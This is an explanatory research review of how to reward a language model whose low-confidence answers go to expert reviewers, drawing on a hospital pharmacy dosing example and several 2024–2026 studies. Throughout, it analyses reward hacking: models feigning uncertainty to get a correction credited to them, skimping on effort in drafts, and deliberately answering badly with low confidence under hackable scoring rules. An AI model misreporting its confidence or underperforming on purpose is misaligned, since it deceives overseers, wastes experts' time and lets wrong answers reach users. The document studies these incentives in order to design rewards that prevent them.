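# Crediting a model for answers that expert reviewers correct

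## How a confidence report decides which answers an expert corrects

Human experts often check part of a language model's output. In a common arrangement, the model answers every question and states how confident it is in each answer. Low-confidence answers go to an expert, who corrects any that are wrong, and the rest go straight to the user. Developers can also train the model on the results by giving each answer a reward, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. They must then decide how much reward to give an answer that an expert has corrected.

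The choice of how to credit corrected answers matters because the model's reported confidence determines whether the expert steps in. Rewarding the model for the expert's version can teach it to report doubt about questions it could have answered well, and to put less work into its own answers. Penalizing it for using the expert's time can teach it to report confidence in answers that are probably wrong.

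### One case through the loop

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a model for dosing questions, and a nurse asks whether a patient with weak kidneys needs less of a certain antibiotic. The model writes an answer, the draft: halve the dose. With it comes a confidence report, a number or phrase for how likely the draft is to be right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives a typical format. The prompt asks for reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a whole number from 0 to 100, and it tells the model that points depend on both the answer and the calibration of the number. (A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70.)

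The letter p stands for the actual chance that the draft is right. Nobody observes p directly, but one can estimate it from repeated attempts. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, had a small model attempt each training problem sixteen times without help and counted the successes.

The pharmacy has set a threshold of 70. The report on this draft is 40, so the system refers the draft to a clinical pharmacist. If the report had been 85, the system would have released the draft to the nurse without expert review. The pharmacist finds that this antibiotic needs no adjustment at the patient's level of kidney function and corrects the answer. The nurse gets the corrected version. The training system then computes a reward for the model, updates the model, and moves on to the next question.

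*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold from two costs, the labour cost of a review and the larger cost of acting on a wrong answer. The cheapest policy refers a case whenever p is below 1 minus the ratio of the first cost to the second. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. The derivation assumes that the confidence report is accurate. If a model overstates its chances by ten points, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by ten points, and too many bad drafts go out unreviewed.

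Experts don't have enough time to prevent such mistakes by reviewing every answer, and each case sent to a busy expert delays the cases behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model the expert's desk as a queue of limited length, with a referral threshold that moves with the backlog. When the queue is full, the system has to release new answers without review. In their tests on medical exam questions, a rule that ignored the queue did badly once the experts fell behind. In their model, and probably in any real deployment, the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it refers that answer. For released answers, the reward has to come from another source, such as an answer key or an automatic checker.

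The confidence report flags a doubtful draft for the pharmacist, but it also affects the model's reward, because only referred drafts go to the pharmacist for correction before the reward is computed. If the report served only as a flag, the model would have no reason to misstate its confidence.

### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model samples an answer, a program or a person scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many recent systems use group-relative updates, in which the algorithm samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1,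 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more probable, while each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58 and becomes less probable. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

The confidence report is part of the sampled output, so the algorithm updates it in the same way as the answer. If outputs that report a confidence of 40 receive more reward on a question than outputs that report 85, the algorithm raises the probability of reporting 40, whether the extra reward came from an honest admission of doubt or from a pharmacist's correction.

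Two terms describe the resulting distortions. Feigned uncertainty is a low confidence report on a case the model could have answered well. Hidden uncertainty is a high confidence report on a case where the model's own answer is unlikely to be right. Both terms refer to behaviour that a reward reinforces, and they imply no intent. Developers can also create the incentive unintentionally. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study agents that gain whenever a user delegates a task to them, and they point out that ordinary tuning on human feedback can produce such an objective.

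An inaccurate confidence report is weak evidence of feigning or hiding, because models misjudge their own accuracy even without an incentive to misreport it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, with no reward for referral. To distinguish feigning or hiding from miscalibration, an experimenter would have to change how the model is rewarded, keep the questions fixed, and check whether the reports change while p stays the same.

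### When to answer, and how to score the report

The classical account of when to hold back an answer is Chow's rule, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, state it for a payment scheme that several groups now use against made-up answers: +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That is more than the 0 from abstaining exactly when

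p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.5, and with λ = 3 when it is above 0.75. The second threshold matches the four-to-one threshold above because, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ = 4.

The value of a referral depends on the expert's answer, while the value of an abstention is fixed. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only mistakes count, the best system refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which referral carries a constant penalty. With an excellent expert, a system that follows Mozannar and Sontag's rule will refer nearly everything, including cases the machine handles well, unless the objective also penalizes using the expert's time.

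Chow's rule depends on an honest report of p, and the standard way to get one is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores a forecaster on the reported probability r and the outcome, so that the forecaster's expected score is highest when r equals the probability the forecaster actually holds. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

The Brier score is the usual example of a strictly proper scoring rule. It gives a reward of 1 − (y − r)², where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of a right answer is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on r, so the average reward is highest when r = p. Reporting 0.3 when the true chance is 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.36. The formula 1 − |y − r| is not proper, because its average is highest at r = 1 when p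 is 0.9 and at r = 0 when p is 0.3. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model's stated confidence with a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper in its standard form.

Under a proper scoring rule, honest confidence earns the best score on average, but training may not produce honest reports. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to state their confidence so that doubtful answers could go to a human or a stronger model. They found that a Brier-style reward tended to push reports towards 0 and 1, which made answers hard to rank. Using those reports on mathematics problems, a user who tolerated 5% errors could accept only 0.8% of the answers. A reward that compared answers across questions raised that share to 42.4%.

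Arghal and colleagues cite two conditions under which guarantees of truthful reporting can fail: the outcome depends on the decision that the forecast prompts, or the forecaster has a stake in that decision. In the pharmacy, a model that earns reward for corrected answers meets both, because its report can bring in the expert, who changes the final answer, and the model is rewarded for the result. A proper score on the report still rewards honesty, but the model's total reward also includes credit for the corrected answer, which can favour a different report. Che and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the model answer and report on every training question and applying the threshold only at deployment, so a low report during training does not bring in the expert.

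### Three ways to pay for a corrected answer

In the dosing question, the draft was wrong and the pharmacist's version is right. Under full output credit, the model receives the reward for the final answer, as if it had written that answer itself. Under partial output credit, it receives a share α of that reward, where α is between 0 and 1. Under draft credit, also called counterfactual crediting, it receives the reward the draft would have received uncorrected, which is zero here. Developers can combine any of these with a review charge, an amount c that they subtract from the model's reward for each referral.

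There is a reasonable argument for full credit. Users care about the answer they receive, and a model with limited capacity may do best by concentrating on the cases its expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a simple classifier and two groups of cases. The classifier can't separate either group properly if it tries to fit both, but it can fit one if the expert takes the other. Their loss function therefore measures the whole system, counting the expert's answer on every deferred case. But in their system a separate function learns from recorded expert decisions which cases to defer, and the model's confidence report plays no part. When the model's own report decides which cases reach the expert, full credit also reduces how much a good draft improves the model's score.

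Kim and colleagues already use partial credit in a related setting, where they train a small model that can ask a stronger model one question while reasoning. If the final answer is correct, the text the small model writes after the call gets the full reward, and the text before the call gets only a fifth of it. The earlier text also gets a separate reward if the small model made the call on the right sort of problem. They split the reward this way because rewarding the final answer alone can encourage too many calls.

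All comparisons of the rules from here on use the same numerical example, which has two kinds of case. On a solvable case, p is 0.9 if the model works hard and 0.3 if it doesn't. Working hard reduces the model's reward by k = 0.1, for instance because the developers penalise long reasoning. On a hard case, p is 0.3 either way. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the release value R(p), which is the expected reward for a draft released without referral, equals p as long as the checking is accurate.

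| Case | Effort | p | Release value less effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Solvable | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hard | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After review, an answer is right with probability q = 0.95, and α is 1 unless the text gives another value. So for referring a hard case, the model earns 0.95 on average under full credit, 0.475 when α is one half, and 0.3 under draft credit. When experts are scarce, a sensible developer would want the model to work on the solvable case and release its answer, and to refer the hard case. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 separates the two cases correctly if the model reports its confidence honestly.

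The figure for q describes a very good reviewer. In general, q depends on the repair rate ρ, the share of wrong drafts that review corrects, and the break rate δ, the share of right drafts that review makes wrong: q = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)ρ. For q to be 0.95 at every p, ρ must be 0.95 and δ must be 0.05, as when an expert in effect answers the question afresh.

Real reviewers can fall far short of that. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routed questions between a model and crowd workers by their confidence. On the items where the model was least confident, the workers alone scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%. Over the whole test set, routing raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The workers were online participants answering questions from many fields, so the result is weak evidence about a pharmacist in a pharmacy, but it is a reason not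 to treat 0.95 as typical.

### Experiments that come close

The ideal experiment would train the same model on the same questions with the same expert, let low confidence trigger correction, and change only the credit rule. It would track the model's confidence reports and the accuracy of its drafts when no expert is available to correct them. Searches of preprints from 2025 onward found no such experiment, so the evidence has to come from settings that share part of this structure.

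Consulting a stronger model is the closest of them. In *RelayLLM*, a small model can issue a command mid-answer to have a larger model write the next stretch of text. If any attempt in a group succeeds without help, an unaided right answer gets a reward of 1.5, while an aided right answer gets 1 minus the share of text the larger model wrote. When Huang and colleagues cut the 1.5 to 1, the larger model's share of the text rose from 1.07% to 4.10%, but average accuracy slipped from 49.52% to 49.34%.

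That looks like a credit rule affecting over-reliance, though the bonus was not the only factor. The full scheme also penalises unaided answers on questions that only aided attempts got right, and it slightly rewards calling on questions that no attempt got right. A simpler rule without any of these terms, correctness minus the larger model's share, kept that share at 0.43%. The bonus seems to have offset the other terms, which favoured calls.

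Huang and colleagues also blocked all calls to the helper after training, which comes close to measuring the draft alone. On the hardest benchmarks, the model trained under the full scheme scored 11.93%, against 13.18% for a model trained without a helper. On easier benchmarks it scored slightly higher, 60.26% against 59.51%. The two models trained on different selections of problems, so small gaps like these are hard to interpret.

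*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for each consultation from task success, much like a review charge. However, it trains only a separate controller, so the working model cannot adapt its effort or its reports, which matter most here. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains the agent itself and rewards each question it asks a human, but the human supplies missing information rather than correcting a finished draft.

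Abstention experiments also let a model choose between answering and holding back, but they involve no expert. Che and colleagues found that training on the +1, −λ, 0 scheme could, within ten updates, make a model abstain on questions it could still solve. This is relevant to how a model can come to overuse a low-confidence option during training, but a model that abstains gets no credit for an expert's correction.

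In self-correction, a model writes a first attempt and then a second, and the developers can reward the second alone or both. This raises the same question of how to credit a draft, except that the model acts as its own reviewer. In work on overridden actions, a supervisor replaces the action an agent was about to take, and the training algorithm has to assign the resulting reward either to the action the agent chose or to the one that took effect.

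## Why reward for the corrected answer weakens the first draft

Suppose that every draft in a batch goes to the expert, and let a be the share of drafts that are right, which is the average of p over the batch. With repair rate ρ and break rate δ, the earlier formula for q then puts the share of right final answers at

ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a.

Under full output credit, this is also the model's average reward. The first term, ρ, doesn't depend on the drafts. If draft accuracy rises by one percentage point, the reward rises by only 1 − ρ − δ points, compared with a full point under draft credit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Confident First, Reflective Second* for a model that re-examines its own answers. It applies equally to a human reviewer because it doesn't depend on who makes the corrections.

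Suppose a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a reviewer fixes 80% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of right ones, a right draft earns 0.98 on average and a wrong draft earns 0.80. The difference is 0.18, less than a fifth of what it would be without the reviewer. If a training group contains one draft of each kind, the two receive the same reward about 79% of the time, nearly always because the reviewer fixed the wrong one. When the rewards are equal, training does not favor the right draft.

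For the independent expert in the running example, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. These add up to 1, so draft accuracy is worth exactly 0. This happens because the expert ignores the draft, and it would happen at any level of skill. A reviewer who ignored the draft and was right only 60% of the time would have ρ = 0.60 and δ = 0.40, and draft accuracy would still be worth 0.

The discount also weakens the incentive to work hard. Suppose that on a solvable case, hard work raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 but carries an effort penalty of 0.1. With the 80% reviewer, the work adds 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 to the reward, barely more than the penalty. With the independent expert it adds nothing, so the model is better off by 0.1 if it doesn't work. Partial output credit makes this worse because it scales down the whole reward, including the part that depends on a good draft. At α = 0.5, the gain with the 80% reviewer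 is only 0.054, while the effort penalty is still 0.1. The incentive is weaker whenever the draft will be reviewed anyway, even if the model doesn't feign uncertainty.

### Paying for the improvement

A developer who wants review to be useful might reward the improvement, meaning the score of the final answer minus the score of the draft. On average that comes to

ρ − (ρ + δ)a,

which falls as the drafts get better. With the 80% reviewer, each extra point of draft accuracy costs the model 0.82 points of reward. A draft that is right from the start and stays right earns 0, while a wrong draft that the reviewer repairs earns 1.

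A milder version rewards the right final answer and adds a bonus b for each repair. Each extra point of draft accuracy then changes the expected reward by 1 − ρ − δ − bρ points. For the 80% reviewer, this is negative whenever b exceeds 0.225, so even a modest bonus can turn a weak incentive to draft well into an incentive to draft badly.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer and then rule on the argument. They warn that rewarding the correction of a flawed first answer encourages the model to make the first answer worse, and they say they observed this exploit in their own code, though they give no figures for it. First answers improved in the models whose results they publish, but the reward for those models also gave full weight to a correct first answer.

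### A video model that reviews its own answers

Lin and colleagues' study of video question answering provides the most direct evidence on the discount. They use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and video as input. The model receives a coarse preview of the whole video, requests up to eight sharper frames, and gives a first answer to a multiple-choice question. It then outputs its confidence and either accepts that answer, looks again at the same frames, or retrieves new ones. A last stage confirms or changes the answer.

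They compare two ways of training this model, both from the same starting point and on the same pool of 42,602 questions. The first, Outcome RL, rewards a right final answer, adds a bonus for repairing a wrong one, and gives the same credit to every part of the output. The second, their own method CoFiRE, credits the first answer only for its own correctness and the later stages for what they change: +1 for a repair, −1.5 for spoiling a right answer, and −0.2 for replacing one wrong option with another. CoFiRE also includes several safeguards for the first answer.

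The table gives accuracy in percent on three tests of video understanding, with the first answer's accuracy before the slash and the final answer's after it.

| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.4 / 60.1 | 65.9 / 65.5 | 58.3 / 57.6 |
| Outcome RL | 60.3 / 60.8 | 65.9 / 67.8 | 57.9 / 61.2 |
| CoFiRE | 64.2 / 64.5 | 69.9 / 71.2 | 62.3 / 65.2 |

On Video-MME, Outcome RL raised the reflection gain (final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy) from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while first-answer accuracy stayed at about 60%. The pattern was the same on the other two tests. Averaged over all three, CoFiRE's first answers were 4.1 points more accurate than Outcome RL's, and its final answers were 3.7 points more accurate. But CoFiRE's reflection gain was smaller on every test, so a developer who chose between the two models by reflection gain would have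 chosen the less accurate one.

Lin and colleagues call the effect of Outcome RL "confidence erosion", where confidence means the measured reliability of the first answer. "Erosion" is a little strong for these results, because first answers stayed nearly the same during training that could have improved them by about four points.

### How much of the gap comes from the reward

Besides separate credit, CoFiRE protects first answers in three ways. The first is an accuracy floor. Lin and colleagues record which training questions a frozen copy of the original model answers correctly, and set the floor ten points below that accuracy. If the running accuracy of first answers drops below the floor, the training program increases the weight on first-answer credit until accuracy recovers. The second is an anchor, which gives the model extra training towards the frozen model's answer, but only on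 questions the frozen model got right and only when the model writes the letter of its choice. The third is gradient protection. When an update that would improve revision conflicts with one that would improve first answers, it removes the conflicting part.

The researchers added these pieces one at a time and tested each version on Video-MME. Separate credit alone raised the accuracy of first answers from 60.3% to 61.0% and of final answers from 60.8% to 61.6%. The anchor added another 1.3 points to first-answer accuracy, and gradient protection added another 1.2. The floor had little effect, raising first-answer accuracy by 0.1 points and lowering final-answer accuracy by 0.2. It allowed a ten-point shortfall, so it may seldom have been active.

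CoFiRE's first answers beat those of Outcome RL by 3.9 points on this test. Separate credit, the change that tests the formula most directly, accounts for 0.7 of those points. Lin and colleagues ran each configuration once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

The formula roughly predicts a small effect here, because the model was poor at correcting its own answers. On questions where it retrieved new frames, the Outcome RL model repaired 26.6% of its wrong first answers. That removes about a quarter of the value of a right first answer, before counting spoiled answers and the repair bonus. A human expert who repairs 80% would remove more than three times as much.

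The incentive therefore also applies when a human expert makes the corrections, and it should be stronger when the expert is good. The other causes apply less. In the video model, the same parameters produce the first answer and the revision, so training the revision can disturb the first answer even when credit is assigned correctly. The anchor and gradient protection address that problem. Training doesn't change the pharmacist, so most of this interference disappears, although the draft and the confidence report still share parameters. The 4.1-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from output credit in a system with expert review, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

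Lin and colleagues also tried to protect right answers by making revision more cautious. When they raised the penalty for spoiling a right answer from 1.5 to 2.0, the model retrieved new frames a third less often, its final accuracy fell, and its first answers did not improve. A pharmacy that told its experts to leave drafts alone unless they were certain would risk a similar drop in final accuracy. Fewer repairs would lower ρ and restore some of the incentive to draft well, but more mistakes would reach patients in the meantime.

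### Earlier protection for first attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains a model to answer a question, then look for an error and answer again without any hint about whether the first answer was right. SCoRe treats the two attempts separately and trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strict penalty keeps the model's first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewards each attempt for its own correctness and gives the second attempt a bonus proportional to its improvement over the first.

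SCoRe gives a bonus for improving on the first attempt, so a correct first attempt leaves less bonus to earn. This doesn't weaken the first attempt because the update for each attempt uses only that attempt's reward. The bonus isn't part of the first attempt's reward, so the model isn't rewarded for making that attempt worse.

On competition mathematics, SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second attempts reached 64.4%. A version trained only on single answers did slightly better on the first attempt, at 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% on the second. On a programming test, SCoRe's first attempts scored 52.4%, against 53.7% for the original model, while second attempts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Even with these protections, training for correction may therefore have left first-attempt accuracy a point or two lower than it would otherwise have been. The programming gap is only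 about two problems, though.

Abbasloo and Cheng later retrained SCoRe on two other models, with three runs each. On Qwen3-8B, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% with SCoRe and to 54.1% with training for accuracy alone. On Gemma-2 9B, it rose from 27.0% to 32.9% with SCoRe, whose runs varied widely, and to 37.0% with training for accuracy alone.

Kumar and colleagues worried mainly about the opposite failure. When they rewarded second attempts without the protective first stage, accuracy on both attempts rose together, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in *Reflect-R1*, which covers video question answering. When they trained all stages at once, the final stage copied the first answer.

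The formula explains this result, even though it looks like evidence against the discount. A reviewer who copies every draft has ρ = 0 and δ = 0, so any gain in draft accuracy carries over fully to the final score. When one model plays both parts, training can therefore raise the final score by improving the model's first answer and reducing its corrections to nothing. This can't happen with a human expert, because updating the model doesn't stop the expert from repairing drafts, so the discount remains.

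### Classifiers that learn around their expert

The same effect appears in the older literature on learning to defer, in which a classifier and a rule for handing cases to an expert are trained together. On deferred cases the expert's answer replaces the classifier's, as with the independent expert above, so the quality of the classifier's answer on those cases has no effect on the result.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss function lets developers choose how far the classifier neglects examples that the expert gets right. For each training example, one part of the loss pushes the classifier towards the right label. If the expert got the example right, another part pushes the system towards deferring, and an adjustable weight multiplies the first part. At a weight of 1, the classifier learns from every example, while at 0 it learns only from those the expert got wrong.

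They tested the weight on artificial data that followed their two-group example, in which a simple classifier can fit only one of the groups. Over 200 trials, the system trained with a weight of 0 was 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the classifier separately and deferred by comparing confidence. It matched the accuracy of a system that was told which group each case came from. At weights of 0.5 and 1, the advantage over separate training disappeared because training still pushed the classifier to fit both groups.

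In this setting, neglect is deliberate, and a developer can test several weights and keep the best one. Output credit imposes a similar weight that nobody chose, and its size depends on how good the reviewer was during training.

### The case for specialisation, and where it breaks down

These results strengthen the argument for letting a model specialise in the cases its expert handles badly. If the expert is always available, a better draft on a case the expert would have fixed benefits nobody, and 1 − ρ − δ is the right weight to give draft accuracy.

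*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument for a model that gets several attempts at a problem and is told after each one whether it was right. To maximise the chance of eventual success, training should weight each attempt by the chance that all later attempts would fail. With two attempts, the weight on the first is 1 − ρ. δ does not appear because the process ends at a right answer, so no later attempt can spoil it. Rewarding the whole sequence for eventual success gives the same training update on average, but with more noise, since it reinforces a wrong first attempt whenever the second succeeds.

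In their experiments on mathematics problems and mazes, this discounted weighting of first attempts gave the highest success rate within the allowed attempts. Models trained with full credit for first attempts gave better first answers and used the fewest attempts, but solved fewer problems. The discount is the better choice for a developer who cares only about the final answer and pays nothing for corrections.

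The argument fails if the expert may be absent. Suppose a model has learned not to work on solvable cases because the independent expert always reviewed them. With the expert present, 95% of the final answers are right. Without the expert, only 30% are right, whereas a model that had kept working would get 90% right. If the effort cost of 0.1 reflects a real expense, such as computing time, the work is worth doing if more than one in six such cases goes unreviewed. A model trained with the expert always present has no incentive to prepare for those cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about fraud detection, where a specialised classifier can't decide the cases that analysts used to handle if the analysts become unavailable.

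Overload has a similar effect, since a full queue forces the system to release drafts that it would otherwise refer. Leitão and colleagues describe fraud teams that can examine perhaps 5% of purchases, and point out that standard methods for learning to defer ignore such limits. Available experts may also be tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If fatigue lowered ρ from 0.80 to 0.60 and raised δ from 0.02 to 0.10, the value of draft accuracy would rise from 0.18 to 0.30, but the model would have been trained at the lower value.

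Mou and colleagues address expert fatigue by tracking the expert's recent record and returning cases to the model when that record worsens. In their tests with simulated experts, this beat methods that assume the expert's performance stays constant. The approach helps only if the model can answer the returned cases, which are the ones a specialised model has not learned to answer well.

Specialisation also relies on referral to catch the neglected cases. In the CoFiRE study, the model's stated confidence was a weak guide to whether its first answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 68% of the time. If referral depended on confidence reports this unreliable, many weak drafts would go out unreviewed.

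The argument for output credit is weakest when developers expect to need the expert less over time. A hospital might pay for extensive review in the first year because it expects referrals to fall as the model improves. But output credit weakens the training signal on the cases where the model must improve for referrals to fall. Ildiz and colleagues themselves suggest giving full credit for first attempts when the goal is fewer attempts.

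Experts may also want to use the draft. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts treat the model's score as one piece of evidence, and that a classifier that has specialised in the cases it doesn't defer gives no useful score on the rest. The formula leaves this out because it treats ρ and δ as fixed whatever the draft contains, but a careful, wrong draft might show the pharmacist where the difficulty lies. Ildiz and colleagues found that full credit for first attempts did worst on an artificial path-finding problem with very strict checking. They suggest that it penalised failed attempts that had helped later ones succeed. Unlike draft credit, output credit can reward a draft for helping in this way.

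Leitão and colleagues propose training the classifier on all cases first and then learning the deferral rule, instead of training both together. Draft credit applies the same idea to a language model. Mozannar and Sontag's experiments give some indication of how much accuracy this loses. On an image task with a simulated human annotator, their jointly trained system was right 96.29% of the time and sent 48% of cases to the annotator. A classifier trained without regard to the annotator, combined with a confidence rule for deferral, was right 95.09% of the time and sent 21%.

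## When a low confidence report pays better than a good answer

Output credit weakens the model's incentive to write a good draft, even if every draft goes to the expert. When the system refers only low-confidence drafts, output credit also rewards the model for reporting doubt. The model can then gain by reporting lower confidence, whether or not it also changes its draft.

On a solvable case, a model that works on the draft and reports its confidence honestly earns R(p) − k on average. If a low report sends the case to the expert, the model earns αq − c instead. Feigning uncertainty therefore pays when

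αq − c > R(p) − k.

In the running example, with full credit, no review charge and accurate checking of released answers, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Skipped effort accounts for 0.1 of the 0.15 difference. The other 0.05 arises because the expert is right more often than the model at its best, so the incentive to report low confidence would remain even if nothing were subtracted for effort. A review charge above 0.15 would remove this incentive, but too large a charge also discourages the model from referring hard cases.

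A model can feign low confidence in a good draft. With the reviewer who fixes 80% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of right ones, a model that works on the solvable case and then reports low confidence ends up with a right final answer 96.2% of the time, and earns 0.862 after the deduction for effort. It would earn 0.854 by referring a careless draft and 0.8 by releasing a good one. The model therefore earns most by writing a good draft and misreporting its confidence. Draft accuracy would be high, but the expert's queue would fill with cases that needed no review.

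If the model gets full credit for the reviewed answer and no deduction for the review, it can expect more credit from referring a finished draft whenever p is below ρ/(ρ + δ). For this reviewer that is about 0.976, far above the pharmacy's threshold of 0.70. A draft with a 90% chance of being right should go straight to the nurse, but the model can expect more credit if it reports a confidence of 69, which sends the draft to review.

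Adding a proper score for the report may not stop the model from skipping the work. Suppose the developers add the Brier reward from earlier, 1 − (y − r)², to the reward for the answer, and the independent expert reviews the answer. Working and reporting 0.9 earns 0.8 + 0.91 = 1.71 on average, while skipping the work and reporting 0.3 earns 0.95 + 0.79 = 1.74. The low report is now accurate, because the careless draft has a 30% chance of being right. It still counts as feigned uncertainty, since the model could have answered well, but a calibration check would not detect this.

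### Confidence rewards that pay for giving up

Chee Heng Tan and colleagues analyse a similar manoeuvre, without an expert, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. In their setting, a model gives an answer and a stated confidence r. It earns f(r) if the answer is right and g(r) if it is wrong, so a model whose chance of being right is p can expect

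E(r, p) = p·f(r) + (1 − p)·g(r).

Some choices of f and g let a model get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they define a non-hackable scheme by three properties. Interpretability means that higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Proper scoring means that the expected reward E(r, p) is highest when the stated confidence r equals the probability p that the answer is right. Best effort means that an honest model's expected reward, V(p) = E(p, p), rises with p. Proper scoring implies interpretability, so a designer only has to check proper scoring and best effort.

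A reward can pass the test of proper scoring and fail the test of best effort. Brier-1 gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the report, (y − r)². Brier-2 subtracts twice the squared error. Log-1 also gives 1 for a right answer, but adds ln r if the answer is right and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. All three reward an honest report, and their formulas give these values of V(p):

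| Chance of being right | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under Brier-1, V(p) is p², so a better chance of being right always raises the average score. Under Brier-2, V(p) is 2p² − p, so a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.12 on average if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. If it writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, it loses nothing. An honest attempt scores better than giving up only when p is above 0.5 under Brier-2, and above about 0.65 under Log-1.

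By a theorem in the same paper, a scheme with smooth f and g is non-hackable in the weak sense, where V may stay level but never fall, exactly when two conditions hold. First, there is a function h(r), never positive, such that f′(r) = (r − 1)h(r) and g′(r) = r·h(r). Second, as r approaches 0, the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. If h is negative everywhere, the scheme is also non-hackable in the strict sense.

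The condition on h ensures proper scoring and makes the slope of V equal to f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same stated confidence. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the gap is smallest at the lowest confidence and only needs to be checked there. Under Brier-1 the gap there is 0, which passes. Under Brier-2 a right answer with a confidence near 0 earns about −1 and a wrong one earns about 0, which fails. Under Log-1 the penalty for a right answer with very low confidence has no limit.

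For Brier-2, the gap becomes positive at r = 0.25. Above that point, a slightly better answer earns slightly more, but up to 0.5 the model would still earn more by giving up. A training run that starts at p = 0.4 could therefore lead the model to answer better or to give up, depending on whether it samples small improvements or refusals.

Safe schemes can also be built from the abstention scoring behind Chow's rule. Such a scheme combines many quizzes scored this way, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A report of r means that the model answers in every quiz with a threshold below r and abstains in the rest, and its reward is a weighted total over all the quizzes. An honest model then answers only where answering raises its expected reward, so it can't do worse than a model that gives up. Tan and colleagues prove that every such total is at least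 weakly non-hackable, and that every weakly non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from constants that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

### What happened in training

To see whether models exploit hackable rewards, Tan and colleagues trained three small open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B). The clearest contrast comes from Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about supplied texts. The researchers removed two texts from each question at random. Easy questions lost only irrelevant texts, medium questions lost one relevant text, and hard questions lost both relevant texts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Abstentions counted as wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

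| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Compared with the correctness reward, Brier-2 reduced the number of right answers by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This is the pattern to expect if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Log-1 reduced right answers more at every difficulty level, as its higher break-even point would suggest. Even on easy questions, average accuracy under the correctness reward was 62.7%, slightly below that point.

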